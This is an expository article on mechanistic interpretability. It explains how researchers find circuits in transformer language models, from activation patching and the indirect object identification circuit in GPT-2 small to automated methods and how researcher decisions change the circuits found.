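# Human-Defined Tasks and Model-Native Units of Computation in Neural Networks

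## Two ways of deciding what to explain in a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by describing its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which an automatic training process sets. People design that process, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A trained network comes with no list of the jobs it does and no labels on its parts, so researchers must first decide what to explain. They have little established theory to help them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative, resting more on human judgement than on compact mathematical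 principles.

A top-down study starts from a task, which is a behaviour, such as adding two numbers, that people have named and defined with a dataset and a success measure. The researcher then looks for the parts of the network that perform it. In bottom-up discovery, the researcher first uses measurements of the network to find inputs or internal parts that belong together, and only then asks what they do. In both cases the researcher proposes units of computation, which are parts of the network, or groups of inputs it handles in the same way, that are meant to make sense as one thing to explain.

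### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026)). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector. The running total at one token position is the residual stream at that position. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, layer n updates the stream h like this:

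h(n) = h(n − 1) + attention(n) + MLP(n)

The attention term comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. It compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues stress that which positions a head draws on is determined separately from what it copies from them, and that each head adds its result independently of the others.

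The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an attention head bringing information about "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same position, after which an MLP layer can combine the two into something specific to the Golden Gate Bridge.

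After the last layer, a step called unembedding gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the next token this way at every position in the text. To write more than one token, it appends the chosen token to its input and runs again.

The adjustable values inside these parts are the network's parameters, or weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes for each input, such as a neuron's output or the residual stream at some layer.

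Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss contains one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training repeatedly moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, using a huge amount of text. Researchers can also compute losses and gradients on single tokens after training, and several bottom-up methods rely on this.

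### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a small subgraph of a network that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Its nodes might be attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge connects one node to a later node that uses what the first added to the residual stream. A network may hold information that it never uses, so observing its activations isn't enough to establish a circuit, and researchers also intervene on the network.

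The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching off a part of the network, for example by setting its output to zero, and checking what changes. If the model could complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" before the ablation but not after, the part mattered. A small drop in performance, however, may understate what a part normally does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), cite evidence that after researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

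Activation patching is more precise, since it replaces an activation with one from another prompt. Zhang and Nanda describe the standard version in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), and it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations. The answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". The answer is "Rome".
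3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the third run moves towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. To measure how far it moves, Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the Eiffel Tower result. Suppose the difference is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. If patching one head brings it to 0, that head scores 0.5. Scoring every head this way shows which ones matter. A single patch can flip the answer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying the residual stream at the word "Tower" from layer 20 of one run into the same layer of the other changed the output from "Rome" to "Paris".

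The direction of activation patching can change which components appear to matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising from noising. Denoising copies activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted one to find what restores a behaviour. Noising copies them the other way to find what breaks it. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, denoising one head restores it, but noising one head has no effect.

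The results also depend on how the researcher builds the corrupted prompt. Some studies swap in another landmark, as above, and others add random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower". When Zhang and Nanda located factual recall in GPT-2 XL both ways, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping did, at layers where swapping showed little effect. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur on ordinary text, and prefer swapping. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue more generally in *Position* (2026) that ablation and patching support claims about how an edit affects a metric over a set of prompts, when the researcher has chosen both. These methods don't show that the parts found are *the* mechanism, or that the result holds for other prompts.

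### Why single neurons make poor units

Someone also has to choose the nodes of a circuit. Using neurons, the seemingly natural choice, causes problems because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. An explanation that treats this neuron as a single unit will be muddled.

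The leading explanation for this is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space taken to represent one property of the input, such as "is written in French". A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network with more features than neurons also can't have a separate neuron for each feature.

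The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. Suppose the network stores a single number, h = a − b, where a and b are the nonnegative strengths of the two features. If only one feature is present, h is positive for the first and negative for the second, so a decoder can recover a from the positive part of h and b from the positive part of −h. This fails only when both features are present and partly cancel, an error called interference. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one in ten thousand. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues state that as the features become rarer, a nonlinear decoder of this kind recovers nearly all the variation in both, whereas every linear decoder misses at least half of it. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions when the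 features are rare and the decoder is nonlinear.

A transformer's residual stream has to carry the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

The case against neurons has limits, though. Polysemantic neurons can arise without any superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, without reference to neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that neurons with one meaning can sit in the same layer as neurons with many. Hu and colleagues seem right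 to recommend treating the choice of unit, whether neuron, head, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis that evidence can overturn. They cite cases on both sides, including single neurons whose manipulation changed a model's behaviour in an intelligible way.

### A mechanism is always a mechanism of something

Biologists faced a similar problem long before transformers existed, and philosophers of science have written about how they handle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that philosophers now widely share. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. Every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, a truism sometimes called Glennan's Law after the philosopher Stuart Glennan, and relevance to that phenomenon determines what belongs to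 the mechanism.

Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* uses muscle contraction to show that a mechanism's boundary can cut across physical borders. The mechanism of contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre's membrane. It excludes much of what is inside, because a cell does many things at once and only some of its parts contribute to contraction. The mechanism for a different phenomenon in the same cell would have a different boundary.

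The same should hold for a neural network. The set of heads that matters for naming the city of a landmark has no boundary until somebody specifies that behaviour, and a slightly different specification may give a slightly different set. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the boundary a human invention. William Bechtel, whom Kaiser discusses, holds that scientists impose the boundaries. Realists reply that our interests determine which phenomenon we study, but once the phenomenon is precise enough, which parts produce it is a fact about the world. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues are closer to Bechtel. They question the assumption that each network has one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

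The realist reply is enough to defend top-down circuit research, since a circuit for a well-specified task can be real, but it doesn't show that the task was a good one to pick. The choice of task can also depend on what researchers learn about the mechanism. Kaiser cites Bechtel and Robert Richardson's observation that findings about a mechanism can force researchers to "reconstitute the phenomenon", so a study can begin with one category and end with another.

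### Choosing behaviours and choosing parts

A researcher explaining a network has to choose which inputs to group as a single behaviour and which parts to divide the network into. These choices are separate, but discussions of "top-down" and "bottom-up" interpretability often treat them as one. The researcher can fix either in advance or leave it to be discovered, so there are four combinations.

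One way is to choose a behaviour and explain it using parts that the network's designers defined. Kevin Wang and others studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification and found a circuit for it. The circuit's nodes are attention heads, which the model's designers specified before training.

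Hu and colleagues point to later work by Samuel Marks and others that builds circuits out of learned sparse features instead of attention heads and neurons. The researcher still chooses the behaviour to explain, but the candidate parts come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

Elhage and colleagues started with attention heads rather than a task, and discovered what the heads do by analysing them. They studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. For a one-layer model, they multiplied out the weights to write the whole computation as a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output scores, with one direct path and one through each head. They could then read each head's path as a set of rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". In two-layer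 models they found what they named induction heads, which look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

**Learning components without a chosen task.** The methods Shi and colleagues survey include learning dictionaries from activations on unlabelled data and splitting the trained weights into components. Neither requires choosing a task first. Researchers look afterwards at what activates each component and try to name it.

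A model-native unit is one whose boundaries come from the network's internals or training rather than from a human task label. Learned features and weight components are the clearest candidates. Attention heads are harder to classify because no task defines them, but engineers choose their number and size. Even the fourth combination still involves people. Williams and colleagues note that experimenters' settings affect how finely a sparse autoencoder divides things up, and Joshi and colleagues warn that whoever names the results may project human concepts onto "alien" structure.

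Whether a network groups inputs the same way people group them into tasks is partly an empirical question. Two inputs share a mechanism if the same parts and operations handle both. Researchers can therefore take the inputs that people assign to one task and test whether a single mechanism handles all of them, and whether it also handles inputs outside the task.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that human-defined tasks may not perfectly match a model's own units of computation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to others. The language model GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on classic stories about false beliefs, but language models did significantly worse after small changes to the stories that left the required inference intact. To a person, the original and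 altered stories pose the same task. Millière and Buckner attribute the drop to the tests' reliance on assumptions about how human minds work, which need not hold for a language model. We can't tell from test scores alone whether a model used a different mechanism for the altered stories or the same one, working badly on unfamiliar input. Finding out requires identifying the parts of the model that handle each set of stories.

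## How a circuit is found for a task that researchers choose

The best-known top-down study is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced by hand the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by current standards, and software now automates most of the tracing, but later circuit studies still follow roughly the same steps.

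### Defining the task

Wang and colleagues chose IOI partly because a simple procedure solves it: find all the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one left over. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them at random with first names, places and objects. Each inserted word was a single token, so that prompts from the same template would line up word for word. Each template came in two versions, one with Mary first and one with John first.

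For contrast, they then made corrupted prompts from the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave the bottle to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats, so nothing marks one name as the right answer.

The measure of success was the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John", and "Mary" scored higher 99.3% of the time. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) explain in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that this measure is more sensitive than accuracy. A head that raises the difference from 3 to 4 changes the measure without changing the answer.

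The logit difference also narrows the question to which of the two names the model scores higher, leaving out all other words. The model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on IOI, presumably because some other word often scored higher than both names.

### Tracing back from the answer

Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of the patched head, so it can't show which later part used the head's output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one connection, from a sender head to a chosen receiver:

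1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run. Hold all other heads at their original values, let the MLPs recompute, and record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

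If the difference falls, the connection helped produce the right answer. The researchers started with the final logits as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero) reduced the difference by a large amount. These heads attend mostly to "Mary". To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers applied each head's weights directly to the representations of names. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers.

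Next, the researchers looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend. They found four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which steer the name movers' attention away from "John". Tracing back one more step, they found heads that detect the repetition of "John". The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven roles.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
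| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the signal to the end of the prompt and turn name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
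| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Move the name if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that when they ablated all three name movers, backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They counted eight heads as backups because each had an effect above 2% after the ablation, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers, and one of the others attends mainly to "John", so the label covers a rather mixed group.

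### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over corrupted prompts from the same template. They then measured the logit difference that remained. Averaging removes information about which name is which but keeps whatever is constant across those prompts, such as the fact that a name belongs in that position. They then applied three criteria to the circuit.

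**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. The circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%.

**Completeness** means that the circuit leaves out nothing the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit with one route is perfectly faithful, but if researchers ablate that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. A complete circuit should therefore still match the model when researchers ablate any subset of the circuit's heads in both. The IOI circuit did so for random subsets and for all the heads with a given role. But a search for the worst subsets found gaps between the circuit and the model as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

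**Minimality** requires that every head in the circuit be needed. A head meets this requirement if removing it changes the score after some set of other heads has already been removed. With the other three induction heads removed, removing head 5.5 cut the score from 2.12 to 0.97. Backup head 9.0 barely passed, since removing it changed the score only from 0.45 to 0.41.

Faithfulness alone can be misleading. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's score, but removing random subsets of heads soon showed that it was incomplete. Neither circuit includes the MLPs, which the researchers left intact in these tests. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred "John".

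### Automating the search

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, and patching every connection separately is expensive. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, inputs and output, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. For an edge from part u to part v, the estimate is

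score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · g

Here z is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The loss is the task metric with its sign reversed. The score is the change in u's output multiplied by how sensitive the loss is to v's input.

This fails when the gradient is zero at the clean prompt even though a large change would matter. Suppose the signal is one number, z, and the loss is 1 − z when z is below 1 and zero otherwise. If z is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, patching raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the loss is flat around z = 2, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

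EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ g(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the vectors for the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts, and g(…) is the gradient when the model runs on the blend in brackets. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. In the example, if the signal changes linearly with the blend, its values are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so it averages −0.4 and the score is (0 − 2) × (−0.4) = 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

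A greedy search next selects a set number of edges by the absolute size of their scores. Using absolute size keeps parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. The method then prunes any node that has lost all its inputs or all its outputs. To test the resulting circuit, Hanna and colleagues feed corrupted activations through every edge outside it and rescale the metric so that 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones. They aim for a score of at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the model's edges.

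EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on six tasks, but the approximation can reduce faithfulness. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves on EAP-IG by weighting each gradient by how far the signal moved during that step. The resulting circuits change as much as EAP-IG circuits or less when researchers draw a new sample of prompts.

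Relevance patching, from *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for the output backwards through the network by fixed rules. One rule treats attention weights as constants. Another applies to activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The rule treats that factor as a constant too. RelP needs only one backward pass, whereas EAP-IG needs one per blend. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on IOI, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of real activation patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching.

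### From single prompts to a task circuit

These methods can score every part on a single prompt, but a task is a whole set of prompts. Hanna and colleagues average each edge's score over all the prompts and then select. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead find a circuit for every prompt and let the prompts vote:

1. Score every attention head and MLP on each of 1,000 prompts.
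2. For each prompt, keep the top K% of parts, for example 10%. This is the prompt's own circuit.
3. Put a part in the task circuit if it appears in at least a share P of those circuits.

If P is 50%, the consensus circuit includes a head that appears in 620 of the 1,000 circuits and excludes one that appears in 300, even if those 300 prompts depend on it heavily. If P is 75%, it excludes both. Li and Subramani use this consensus circuit to measure consistency and specificity. To test separately whether the circuit matters at all, they ablate it and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating a random set of parts outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. This control is useful because removing a tenth of almost any network will do some damage.

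The cut-off strongly affects a circuit's size but sometimes has much less effect on its performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studies a different task, reports that moving the cut-off one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two or three, but changed a measure of how well circuits transfer between groups of inputs by at most 5.5 percentage points.

### Where human decisions enter

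Hanna and colleagues define a task in circuit research as pairs of clean and corrupted inputs and a metric. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the ablation method is also part of the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so researchers know how it works. At each position, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each token. If researchers ablate this edge by setting it to zero, the program breaks, so the edge belongs to the circuit. If they instead substitute its value from another prompt, nothing changes, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge doesn't belong. Both answers are correct, and which one applies depends on whether working out positions counts as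 part of the task.

An IOI study contains at least nine such decisions. The choice of prompt template is perhaps the most obvious, since *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces distinct circuits for different formats of IOI prompt.

| Decision | Wang and colleagues' choice | Effect of choosing differently |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 15 patterns, two name orders | Different formats give different circuits (Franco and colleagues) |
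| Contrast | Three unrelated names | If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, a name still repeats, so a part that merely signals "some name repeats" should drop out |
| Replacement value | Average over corrupted prompts | Zero can bring in parts that carry constant information (Miller and colleagues) |
| Kind of part | Attention heads | With MLPs as candidates, they make up over 90% of EAP-IG circuits in two Gemma 2 models (Li and Subramani) |
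| Metric | Logit difference | With KL divergence, which compares all output probabilities, EAP-IG no longer lags far behind exact patching on IOI (Hanna and colleagues) |
| Token position | Each head counts only at certain words | Ablating at every position lowers the same circuit's faithfulness (Miller and colleagues) |
| Search method | Path patching by hand | EAP-IG and RelP circuits for one task share only 23% of their combined parts on average (Li and Subramani) |
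| Threshold | 2% for backup heads | The next threshold changes circuit size two- or threefold (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) |
| Pooling of prompts | Average effect | Requiring a neuron to appear in every prompt's circuit leaves almost no neurons (Li and Subramani) |

The faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average before or after taking percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging first gives 3 out of 3, or 100%. Taking percentages first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit by taking percentages first. Some single prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Wu and colleagues attribute such extremes mostly to the definition of the score, which divides by the full model's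 effect and so becomes very large when that effect is small.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven decisions at once for IOI in GPT-2 small, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour occurs mainly in early layers (41% of circuits) and that it occurs mainly in late layers (28%).

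Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and two circuits at those extremes can share at most 0.1% of their combined edges. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, two of them still disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of equal size. So the methods do find something real, though less than a single published circuit suggests. Holding the metric constant reduced disagreement more than holding any other decision constant, while the choice of prompts made almost no difference to the conclusion.

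The sample of prompts can still change which circuit is found. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), this happens because any such method must pool scores over a limited set of prompts and then apply a cut-off, which can turn small fluctuations into different circuits. Some current software checks for this. The standard protocol in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, repeats the search on three resamples of the data and reports how much the circuits overlap.

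### Turning a circuit into a prediction

A study that fixes its task in advance can make predictions that might fail, because it has a clear hypothesis, a control condition and a measurable criterion of success. If GPT-2 small rules out "John" because "John" appears twice, then repeating "Mary" too should make it less reliable at choosing "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. The average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, as a control, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

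This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit. On the new prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This pattern occurs in neither the original nor the corrupted prompts, so their analysis doesn't cover it.

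## When one task uses several mechanisms

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by averaging over prompts with different wordings and with the two names in either order. An average can't show whether GPT-2 small handles all those prompts the same way. If half of them depended on one set of heads and half on another, the averaged circuit would contain both sets and could still score well. To detect such a split, researchers have to trace prompts one at a time, or at least sort them into groups, before averaging.

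### Tracing a circuit for every prompt

Franco and colleagues trace single prompts with ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), which explains why each attention head attended where it did. ACC++ needs one run of the model on one prompt, followed by arithmetic on the saved activations and the model's weights, whereas activation patching needs a second prompt and many runs.

Take head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, on the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". At the final "to", the head attends to "Kelly". Before softmax turns scores into attention weights, the score for this pair of words is

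score(to, Kelly) = Σ σₖ · (x(to) · uₖ) · (x(Kelly) · vₖ), summed over k

Here x(to) and x(Kelly) are the residual streams at the two words. The other terms come from a singular value decomposition of the head's weights, which splits the weights into channels, 64 per head in GPT-2 small. Channel k has a strength σₖ, a direction uₖ for the attending word and a direction vₖ for the attended word. Since the residual stream is the sum of what earlier parts of the model have added, the score also splits into one contribution for each pair of an earlier part and a channel. A candidate signal is what one part adds along one channel.

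ACC++ then works backwards from the answer:

1. Start with the parts that directly raise the score of the right answer.
2. For each head among them, list the candidate signals at the attending word and, separately, at the words it could attend to.
3. Estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight, using integrated gradients, the averaging technique in EAP-IG. The estimate uses the weight after softmax, so a signal counts only if it favours "Kelly" over competing words.
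4. Remove signals in order, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
5. Repeat for the heads that sent those signals, until none remain.

For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, or about 0.16 for 16 tokens. Suppose the head's attention weight on "Kelly" is 0.6. Removing the largest signal lowers the weight to 0.4, and removing the second largest as well lowers it to 0.1. The search stops because the weight is now below the threshold, and those two signals become edges.

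The resulting circuits for GPT-2 small average 154 edges, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. However, the threshold is a rule of thumb, and the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce its signal. The removal test also measures the effect on a head's attention rather than on the model's answer, although Franco and colleagues found that ablating the selected signals affected IOI performance much more than ablating random ones.

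Each prompt's circuit is a set of edges labelled by channel. The distance between two prompts is the Jaccard distance between their circuits, which is 1 minus the fraction of edges in either circuit that appear in both. Circuits of 150 and 160 edges that share 110 contain 200 distinct edges, so their distance is 1 − 110/200 = 0.45. Average-linkage clustering then starts with every prompt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average.

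### The order of the names

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced those that the model answered correctly. In an ABBA prompt, the right answer, A, is the first name mentioned, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In a BABA prompt, such as the one about Jack and Kelly, it is the second.

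A split that appears in one model can be absent from another. The circuits from GPT-2 small formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. Those from Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed many small clusters that depended mostly on wording and little on name order. The circuits from Gemma-2 2B separated somewhat by name order, but without a sharp boundary, and several clusters mixed both name orders and wordings.

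The clusters became clearer when the researchers compared edges instead of heads and MLPs, and clearer still when they included channels. This suggests that much of the difference lies in the signals passed between parts that both kinds of prompt use. To represent each cluster, the researchers chose the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. They then added up the signals arriving at each head and compared the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and negative for ones that point in partly opposite directions. Head 5.9 received almost identical signals in the two GPT-2 small circuits. Head 9.9 did the same job in both, attending from "to" to the right name, but the similarity was negative for the signals at "to" and near zero for those at the attended words.

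A language model wrote descriptions of these signals from examples of text where each was strong. On the Jack and Kelly prompt, four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, one of Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt the right name is the first of the pair, so a signal marking the second item can't pick it out. On those prompts, head 9.9 receives signals with vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in structures that repeat or mirror something earlier.

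The "second item" label has decent support, since the signal is also strong in code where a variable such as "a2" follows "a1". The ABBA labels are too general to explain much about how the model picks out the name. In an automated check of thousands of signals, another language model used the descriptions to reliably tell real examples from random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

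### The same heads in four languages

Translating a prompt changes nearly every word but keeps the task the same. Franco and colleagues traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, a multilingual model, and found largely the same heads and MLPs in all four languages. When they clustered the circuits by their signals, the prompts separated first by name order and then, within each order, by language. So mGPT reuses its heads across languages, but some of the signals they receive are specific to one language. Gemma-2 2B also reused its components, but its circuits clustered by language and not by name order.

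Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. Across the six language pairs, the average distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with a measure of how much the languages differ in syntax, and at 0.88 with a measure of how distantly related they are. The figures for Gemma-2 2B were 0.80 and 0.84. Six pairs is very few, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Three of the pairs join English to a Romance language and the other three join two Romance languages, so the correlations may mostly reflect the difference between English and the Romance languages.

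Some changes in prompt format leave more of the mechanism unchanged. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that describe the task in an instruction. On average, 73% of the attention heads that represent a given task were the same for both kinds of prompt, and these heads produced the same outputs in both.

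### Sorting prompts before looking for circuits

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed tasks to test how misleading a single circuit can be when its dataset contains several mechanisms. They used IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in one of them. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. As before, a faithfulness score of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches its performance on corrupted prompts.

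In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition, so neither circuit explains the other task. A circuit with the same number of edges, found from a half-and-half mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It was largely two circuits joined together, which can't be seen from its scores. With EAP, the cruder version of the search, two of nine mixtures didn't show this effect.

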